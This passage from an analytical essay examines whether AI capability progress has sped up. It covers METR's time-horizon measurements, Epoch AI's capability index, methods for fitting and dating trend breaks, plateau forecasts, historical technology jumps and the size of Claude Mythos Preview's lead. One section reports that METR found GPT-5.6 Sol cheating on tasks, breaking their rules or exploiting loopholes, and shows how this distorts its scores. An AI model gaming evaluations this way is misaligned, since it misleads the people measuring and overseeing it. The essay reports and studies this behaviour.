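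Witkin's complaint that the tasks are unrealistic is harder to dismiss. Software has to be able to score the AI's answers to each task, and the AI never has to coordinate with anyone. METR rated its tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, and those from HCAST and RE-Bench averaged 3.2. Writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. Progress on messy work could be slower, and Naam argues that it is inside OpenAI.

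### Where the time horizon runs out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model passes and some that it fails. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

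METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration at the time was real or a statistical artefact.

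METR also found a mistake in its own calculation and corrected it on March 3, 2026. The fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little flatter than the data warranted. This inflated the 50% horizon for the strongest models, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to reduce the horizon for weak models, so the mistake had made growth look somewhat faster than it was.

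Other choices affect the estimate as much. If METR leaves out public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench problems on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The human times are noisy too. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and the lengths of the tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers that range very uncertain. All these results lie within the published interval, but most are below the central estimate, so for the best models that estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

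In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", along with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable. This lower bound is of little use for measuring pace. The frontier had advanced by 0.4 doublings since Opus 4.6 if the true value was 16 hours, but by 1.4 doublings if it was 32 hours.

Marcus argues that the suite has plenty of room left at 80% success. He is right that the 80% horizons are much shorter; Opus 4.6's was only a little over an hour. These horizons avoid the shortage of long tasks, but they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In METR's comparison, other reasonable shapes raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

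The main difficulty in measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was deciding what counts as a success. METR (2026) detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. Figures quoted by R&D World show that the estimate depends on how METR treats those attempts.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
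|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that would correspond to a year and a half of progress at a doubling every four months. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work that nobody asked for. Leaving the attempts out removes data on some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

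The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20 extends the scale with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and puts the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about a human working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and seem to rest on tasks whose length METR has estimated. In METR's March analysis, about one estimate in five was off by more than a factor of four.

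Models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these cannot be placed on the original scale because software cannot mark them as passed or failed.

### Does capability have a natural scale?

The two scales have more in common than their charts suggest. METR's equation is the ECI's equation with log h in place of the model's ability and log t in place of the difficulty. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Their conversion is

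horizon in minutes = e<sup>3.69C − 4.58</sup>.

On their scale, the frontier was rising linearly by 0.55 units a year. Since e<sup>3.69 × 0.55</sup> is about 7.6, the horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. The same models therefore show linear progress on their scale but exponential growth in the horizon.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither picture is the true one because capability has no natural scale. One degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but test results have no such fixed unit. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. In the ECI, the logistic curve sets the size of each step, making a rise in score from 27% to 50% equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

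Treating minutes as amounts of capability leads to strange results, even though minutes are a real unit. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, after METR's correction. The step between them is 426 minutes, more than the whole distance from zero to Opus 4.5, which would make an update that came ten weeks after its predecessor a greater advance than all earlier AI progress. If we count doublings instead, the step is 1.3, compared with about 13 from GPT-2's two-second horizon in 2019 to Opus 4.5, so the update amounts to about a tenth of the earlier progress.

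Lewis suspects that the exponential has more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves in an afternoon might take a layperson weeks of studying textbooks, yet few would call the student a hundred times as able. If human time generally rises this way, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

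He considers economic measures the least bad option, since people care directly about what AI is worth. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one such measure, METR's "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A dollar figure is easy to interpret, but it changes with wages and computing prices as well as with the AI's ability.

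A defender of the ECI or the time horizon can reply that a scale does not need natural units to show a change in pace relative to its own past. Suppose the frontier switches overnight from 6 points a year to 14, roughly the rates Epoch AI finds for models without and with reasoning. Converting points y into another measure f(y) multiplies the rate of progress by f′(y), the conversion's slope at that level. If the conversion is smooth, this factor is the same just before and just after the switch. So the pace rises 2.3-fold at the switch, whether the scale is in points, minutes or any other smoothly related unit.

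A claim that progress is slowly accelerating has no definite meaning unless it specifies a scale, because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. A sudden break is safer evidence of a change in pace, provided the scale itself has no kink at that point.

Lewis suspects that both scales have a kink in the same place. METR's suite joins very short tasks to longer ones from HCAST. Small gains in reliability per step sharply raise success on long tasks, so models that improve at a constant rate would seem to speed up as they move from the short tasks to the long ones. The trend does bend near that transition, in 2024. The ECI changed in a similar way at about the same time, when researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models excel. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as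 earlier ones. The two scales may therefore agree because of a shared artefact.

The objection affects the two scales to different degrees. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so steeper tests alone should not bend its trend if the logistic curve fits them all. The shift in subject matter is a bigger problem for it. METR estimates one slope per model and applies it to both short and long tasks, so its calculation does not correct for the change where short tasks give way to long ones.

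A single test that covers the whole period would avoid the problem of joining old benchmarks to new ones. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, comes close to this and shows no acceleration in 2024. Lewis sees this as evidence for his explanation but calls the overall case far from conclusive. One benchmark may also not reflect a real change elsewhere.

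## How can a change of speed be detected?

To find out whether AI progress has changed speed, an analyst chooses a measure of capability, decides which models count, fits several curves to their scores and compares how well each curve predicts later scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) follows these steps and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

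### Choosing the measures and the models

Epoch AI used the ECI, METR's time horizon, and two more indexes that it built. One combines several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath, and the other uses the machine-learning problems in WeirdML V2. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon so that exponential growth appears as a straight line.

Agreement between measures is weaker evidence if they share data. The ECI is based on Ho and colleagues' scale, whose benchmarks include FrontierMath and two other tests from the mathematics index. An acceleration in mathematics alone would therefore show up in both the index and the ECI, though less strongly in the ECI.

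Analysts usually include only models that set a new record on release. But if companies start releasing small updates more often, the chart gets more recent points, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with three other datasets: the main numbered releases from three companies, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that rises evenly from one record to the next. Its main conclusions held in all four versions.

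### Fitting rival curves

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. Here y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are numbers that the fit determines.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | It stays constant |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | It can jump, change slope or both |
| Broken line | A line with at most one bend | It changes once, if the data justify a bend |
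| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t<sub>0</sub>)<sup>p</sup>, with p above 1 | It rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be<sup>ct</sup> | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t<sub>0</sub> − t) | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

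None of the curves Epoch AI compared levels off at a ceiling, so the comparison could not have favoured an S-curve. The two curves made of straight pieces can still show a slowdown.

### Predicting unseen scores

A curve with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit the data more closely, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. Epoch AI instead used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its prediction error on the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, it chose the error over the six months after the fitted data as its main criterion.

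In the invented slope change from the first section, the scores for the first six quarters are 100, 102, 104, 106, 110 and 114. The best straight line through them predicts 115.6 and 118.3 for the next two quarters, while a line with a bend at quarter four predicts 118 and 122. The actual scores are 118 and 122, so the straight line misses by about 3 points on average and the bent line matches them exactly. If an analyst had fitted both lines to only the first four quarters, both would have predicted 108 and 110 for quarters five and six, when the actual scores were 110 and 114. The test can detect a bend only if the fitted data include scores from after it.

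On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted worse than curves that allow for acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

To test how fragile the ranking was, Epoch AI compared the curves again after leaving out single observations or blocks of a tenth of the daily data. Several accelerating curves remained plausible on individual measures, so the acceleration is better established than its shape. The shape matters for forecasts because two straight lines imply a steady new pace, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies ever faster progress. Later data favour the steady pace, at least for a while. In Epoch AI's figures of September 2026, the frontier rose at almost exactly the same rate from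 o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, to GPT-5 as it did from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The pair of lines also has an advantage over the other curves because it relies on knowing which models are reasoning models, a distinction analysts could not have drawn in early 2024. The distinction also isn't clean, since companies began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months.

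Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests that the test may miss the skills that improved most. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of speed might have gone undetected. The result weakens the case for a general acceleration but does little to refute the other three.

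Those three are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in areas without such checks.

Companies may also improve mainly on the tests they advertise. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading companies had reported and once from benchmarks that none of them had. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. So there is little sign that scores are generally inflated, although this comparison measures the level of ability and would not reveal a difference in pace.

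### Dating the break

Epoch AI had estimated the date of the change in an earlier analysis, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set records. It fitted a broken line to the records,

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ),

where τ is the date of the bend, b is the pace before it and b + c the pace after it. Of 5,000 candidate dates, April 8, 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The pace rose there from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase of 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%. For the time horizon it found an increase of 40% in October 2024.

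Two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters favoured the broken line over a straight one, by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. But 17 data points are too few to estimate the size or date of the ECI's speed-up precisely. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

Even the end of that interval falls before the first reasoning models. This may be because the two halves of a broken line have to meet, so it cannot represent a jump. In Epoch AI's later figures, the line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, 4.7 points above the line for other models, and rises 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it meets the other line 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. Forcing the two lines to meet will therefore place the bend months before the jump.

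| Analysis | Date of the change | Pace before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | April 2024 | 8.3 and 15.5 points a year | 1.85-fold |
| Epoch AI, time horizon | October 2024 | | 1.4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, models from 2023 on | April 2024 | 0.35 and 0.69 units a year | 1.95-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, earlier models included | Mid-2024 | | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI, ECI by type of model | No fitted date | 6 and 14 points a year | 2.3-fold |

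The last row compares ordinary models with reasoning models over overlapping periods. The slower line, for ordinary models, runs until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when reasoning models had already held the record for months. It therefore shows how fast ordinary models were improving, which is slightly different from how fast the frontier moved before September 2024.

All of these estimates point to an acceleration in 2024, and a reasonable summary of the fitted breaks is that progress became somewhat less than twice as fast. They can't rule out Lewis's suspicion that the scales themselves have a kink at that time, because a statistical test on the finished scores can't distinguish a change in the models from a change in the tests.

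### Why the starting date matters

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the larger task suite in January, gives three estimates of how fast the time horizon doubles. They differ because they start in different years. The last column applies each estimate to the time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Implied horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
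|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

If progress sped up in 2024, the estimate that starts in 2019 averages the old pace with the new one and is too slow for recent years. The estimate that starts in 2024 is too fast, because it begins after a lull. In the original METR measurements that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of 6.6 minutes in April 2024. A line from GPT-4 to the 289 minutes first measured for Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 171 days. A line from GPT-4 Turbo to the same end point gives 109 days, because it leaves out thirteen slow months.

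The ECI shows the same lull. In Epoch AI's longer series, the frontier gained about 17 points in the fifteen months before GPT-4 and less than 2 in the thirteen months after it. The pace before GPT-4 was about 13 points a year, not far below the pace since 2024. The early scores are very uncertain (the interval for GLaM, the record holder in December 2021, runs from 89 to 116), so this comparison is weak evidence. But it suggests that part of the 2024 acceleration was a recovery from an unusually slow year.

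The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. According to the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days with new tasks and new testing software, so measured progress became 26% faster without any change in the models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR notes that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* gives METR's later fits, which include models up to April 2026, as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

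A recent starting date also leaves fewer points, so each has more influence. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve rather than the latest value, and says it hardly matters whether the top model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. This is good advice for a long series, but in a short one the latest value largely determines the slope. The original interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes. A line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 17 months earlier, to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 205 days at the low end of that interval and 86 days at the high end. The slope of a regression through all the models in between would also change, but by less.

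A doubling time is easier to interpret if the reader knows when the data begin, which tasks METR used and how many record-setting models the period contains. A later starting date alone may change the quoted figure from "seven months" to "three months".

### How soon a change becomes visible

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly an acceleration would show up in the data. They simulated models whose ability rose at roughly the real pace until a chosen date, then at least twice as fast. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers added random noise, discarded scores near 0% and 100%, and estimated the models' abilities from the remaining scores. They then fitted a broken line to the frontier, without specifying where the bend was, and counted an acceleration as detected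 if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Noise caused the longest delays. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

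This speed came with a high rate of false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose a real doubling is under way in one period out of ten and the method catches every case. In 100 periods it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right. A claim of a newer acceleration, like the one METR has made about Anthropic, therefore needs more support than a single bend in a fitted trend line.

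A fixed threshold can also miss a real change. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to real scores, they found the 1.95-fold speed-up of April 2024, but it fell just short of the twofold threshold, so the method would not have flagged it. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that deserve a closer look, and suggest that better statistical techniques could reduce the errors.

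A simpler check is to record a forecast and compare it with later results. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, extended to January 1, 2027, reaches 170 points, with a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.4 for a new record model released that day. A model would have to be more than five months ahead of the trend to score above that interval, and even then the result might be due to chance. Two or three such models in a row would be much harder to attribute to chance. But the interval is wide enough that a modest change of pace could go unnoticed for several releases.

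### The case for a plateau

The measurements that Epoch AI sees as a sign of acceleration can also fit a curve that is about to flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record models, the last being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 19, 2025. The curve reached its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, on June 6, 2025. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve.

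That comparison favours the S-curve in two ways. The paper calculates both errors on the data used to fit the curves, which doesn't test how well either curve predicts new data. It also measures errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to logarithms. A 20-minute error therefore counts the same for a model with a 5-minute horizon as for one with a 162-minute horizon, though it is proportionally much larger for the first. The paper acknowledges both problems.

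The paper's two-curve version multiplies the ability of the underlying model by a factor for reasoning:

h = γ<sub>1</sub> × b × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × r).

Here h is the time horizon, b is the S-curve for ordinary models, and r is the S-curve for reasoning, which applies only to reasoning models. The other two numbers set the scale. In the fit, b passed its inflection point in November 2024, and r was projected to pass its own on June 6, 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026 and then flattens.

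A single S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's measurements put the frontier at about 100 minutes in June 2025, so if the inflection came then, the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the paper's data, scored 289 minutes, although its interval reached well below 200. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, four days before the date on the paper, ruled out that ceiling, because METR's interval for it started at 300 minutes. The new task suite can't account for the difference, since it had raised the figure for Opus 4.5 by only half an hour.

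The two-part forecast is harder to test because it departs from the exponential only in July 2026, but it implies a rough limit. By June 2026, the curve for ordinary models should be nearly flat and the reasoning curve should be halfway to its maximum, so the horizon could double only about once more. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about 5.6 hours at the start of July, so the plateau would be near 11 hours. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, and its lower bound for an early Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours.

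Both values are near the limit of what METR's January suite could measure. A true plateau at 20 hours would have looked much the same as continued doubling, so the lack of higher readings in the summer was no evidence that growth had stopped. The rapid improvement that Kinniment and colleagues found on longer tasks in November is better evidence. If the third-hand figure of about a working week is right, the best models are at more than three times the implied limit. The ECI is less useful because Epoch AI's data end in mid-August, only six weeks after the two forecasts diverge.

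The fitted numbers have done badly, but the reasoning behind them could still be right. Far below its ceiling, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, because σ(z) is close to e<sup>z</sup> when z is very negative. Data from that stretch therefore reveal hardly anything about where the ceiling is. An analyst can always fit a later bend and a higher plateau, and a defender of the exponential can always say that the bend has not come yet. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* concedes that the data alone can't decide between the two, and says it was meant to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. Its central claim, that progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough, can be tested only if someone specifies in advance what would count as a breakthrough.

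## How big is a jump, and how often do technologies make one?

Fitting curves is a way to find lasting changes of slope. For a one-off jump, it is more useful to ask how long the old trend would have taken to reach the new level. A formula for this comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which explains how that research group compared jumps in technologies as different as ships and explosives:

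jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ old yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new version now reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. Measuring from the trend line gives the same answer, because the technology would have reached 610 by now at the old rate, and the new version is 190 units above that.

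The same calculation helps distinguish a level jump from a slope change. In the first section's invented scores, the level jump stays one quarter ahead of the old trend, while the slope change's lead grows from one quarter to four quarters by quarter eight.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, made one of the largest jumps on record. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year. It then rose from 35 kelvins in 1986 to 93 in 1987, a gain equal to about 140 years of progress at the old rate.

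Measuring a jump in years of progress at the earlier pace avoids the problem that capability has no natural unit, but the result can depend heavily on whether the analyst extends the old trend as a straight line or an exponential. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times that of TNT. If the old trend was exponential, doubling every 500 years, a calculation using logarithms gives a jump of about 5,600 years, compared with about three million years for a straight line.

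### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It counted every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. Jumps from noisy or sparse trends did not qualify, because a point far from such a trend is less surprising.

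The study found 88 jumps, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The 14 jumps came from ten events, because one event can make several trends jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten, from an Egyptian pyramid to the first intercontinental missile.

Jumps were far more common in single features, such as a ship's size or a building's height, than in measures closer to a product's purpose.

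| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Overall performance of a product | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

A single feature is easier to increase because builders can sacrifice other features for it. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades. But the size of this jump depends on the assumed curve. British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on that steeper curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

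Steady progress can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes could not fly that far until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as liners, so the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped by centuries' worth of progress. Grace notes that someone watching the trends could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when rockets first had the range to cross an ocean.

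Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. After the 1987 jump, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvins a year, 14 times the old rate. The pyramids are a counterexample, because they reached 146.5 metres within about a century and then nothing taller was built for nearly four thousand years. Grace calls the link between jumps and faster growth a quick observation that needs checking.

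The 32% probably overstates the chance that any given technology will make a large jump, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions from social media, a bounty offered to readers and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, then favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts therefore describes its counts as a loose upper bound. A rougher tally of 50 technologies found 12 big jumps. Its guess that a third of them would hold up as large and robust implies a rate of 8% of technologies.

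Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly reduced errors in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

A ten-year threshold is also nearly impossible to reach in a field that moves as fast as AI does now. The ECI's trend line rises 14 points a year, so a model would have to score about 140 points above it. The frontier rose only 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. It is more useful to compare jumps of a few months with a technology's ordinary ups and downs.

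### Normal scatter around a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured those ups and downs in the costs of 53 improving technologies. They chose the data mainly for its availability, so their sample is a better guide to ordinary technologies than a collection of suspected jumps. Their basic model is a random walk with drift,

y<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t−1</sub> + μ + n<sub>t</sub>,

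where y<sub>t</sub> is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and n<sub>t</sub> is a random shock. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a lucky year leaves the technology permanently ahead of its old trend line. In other words, small level jumps, up and down, are part of normal progress.

They tested the model by choosing past dates and forecasting later costs from the five yearly changes before each date. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, errors grew with the length of the forecast about as they would in a random walk where good and bad years tend to come in runs. The trend did change for some technologies, but these breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

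Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. On average, the typical yearly shock (one standard deviation) was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, with both measured in logarithms. Dividing the shock by the yearly improvement converts the shock into years of progress.

| Technology | Yearly improvement | Typical yearly shock | Shock in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
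| DRAM memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

In a typical year, a technology can easily move six months to a year and a half ahead of or behind its trend. These errors add up over time. A ten-year forecast for solar modules is typically off by about seven years of progress, even with 33 years of past data.

This scatter remains under a different forecasting method, Wright's law, which predicts costs from the total number of units produced instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of Wright's law usually have the same sign as those of a time trend and are about as large.

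These figures measure costs rather than capability, so they are only a rough guide to AI. If AI were as noisy as the average fast-moving technology, and the shocks in different months were independent, a typical shock over two months would equal nearly four months of progress in size.

### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. Anthropic compared Mythos with earlier models using the AECI, its own version of the ECI. It calculated how much steeper the trend became after a bend at one of two earlier models.

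| Position of the bend | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

One forum analysis multiplied the two months since Opus 4.6 by the larger ratio and concluded that Anthropic had made 8.6 months of progress in that time. That figure is almost certainly too high. Mythos is the only new record after the later bend, so a single score determines the slope. At 67.4 points a year, Anthropic would have gained 11 points in two months, but on its chart Mythos is only 7 or 8 points above Opus 4.6. Eight points is about six months of progress at the old pace. Since two months had passed, the jump was about four months.

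Anthropic published a more direct figure nine days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. It drew a straight line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos was 5.8 points above the line, which equals about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above it, or less than a month ahead. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi took this as a sign that Mythos had been above trend because it could make use of its extra size. One model is not enough to show whether the pace stayed higher afterwards.

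The size of the jump also depends on the announcement date, because each additional month of elapsed time makes the jump a month smaller. Anthropic may have announced Mythos unusually early in its development, since it did not plan a general release. If so, part of the five months is due to the early announcement.

Gary Marcus responded to the alarm over Mythos by saying that the model was not far off trend on the ECI. Epoch AI's September 2026 table has no score for Mythos, but it shows how much scatter is normal. For a record-setting model released on April 9, 2026, the trend line gives 159.6 points, with a 90% interval of 156.7 to 164.2. A model could therefore be nearly four months ahead of the line and still fall within the interval.

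Marcus and Anthropic can both be right, because they compared Mythos with different trends. Anthropic measured it against earlier Claude models, while Epoch AI's line follows the best model from any company. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public index, about 2 points below that line. If a point is worth the same on both scales, adding 8 points puts Mythos at about 163, or three months ahead of the line. That estimate is inside the interval, though none of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in the table was more than six weeks ahead. Two weeks after Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came within about a point and a half of the estimate.

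This estimate is rough, since the AECI includes internal tests and Anthropic may have done better on those than on public ones. Ramez Naam used a Claude model to help him do his own conversion to the public scale and also found a less impressive result, but at least one score on his chart doesn't match Epoch AI's. thezvi prefers the comparison within the Claude series, which is the right one for judging how much Anthropic gained from one model to the next, but judging the pace of AI as a whole requires the line for the whole field.

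### Turning points into hours

The forum analysis then converted the jump into a time horizon. It assumed that the horizon had been doubling every three months, so 8.6 months of progress meant almost three doublings. It started from METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and arrived at a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos, more than two working weeks.

METR later reported at least 16 hours for an early version of the model, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 87-hour figure depends heavily on each of two uncertain assumptions.

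| Doubling time | Horizon after 6 months of progress | Horizon after 8.6 months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 48 hours | 87 hours |
| 4 months | 34 hours | 53 hours |
| 7 months | 22 hours | 28 hours |

Only the 87-hour figure falls outside METR's interval. Because the conversion is exponential, a modest error in points or in the doubling time becomes a large error in hours. The conversion also assumes that Mythos improved as much on METR's software tasks as on the benchmarks in the AECI.

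METR's figure is inconclusive because its task suite is unreliable above 16 hours. Anthropic also reported that Mythos had completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. This is consistent with a longer horizon, but three tasks is a very small sample.

Extending the trend makes the error larger. The analysis includes a scenario, which it describes as unlikely, where the horizon doubles every month for the rest of 2026. Those seven doublings would turn 87 hours into more than five working years by December, and 16 hours into about one.

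## Did progress speed up again after October 2025?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was too new for anyone to tell whether Anthropic had made a one-off jump or moved to a faster pace. By late October, Anthropic had trained several more models, and METR had seen their scores, including those of three models the public cannot use. METR's November 5 assessment makes a good case that Anthropic has sped up on tasks with checkable answers. The case that the whole field has sped up again is weaker, and people disagree about the cause.

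### What METR saw

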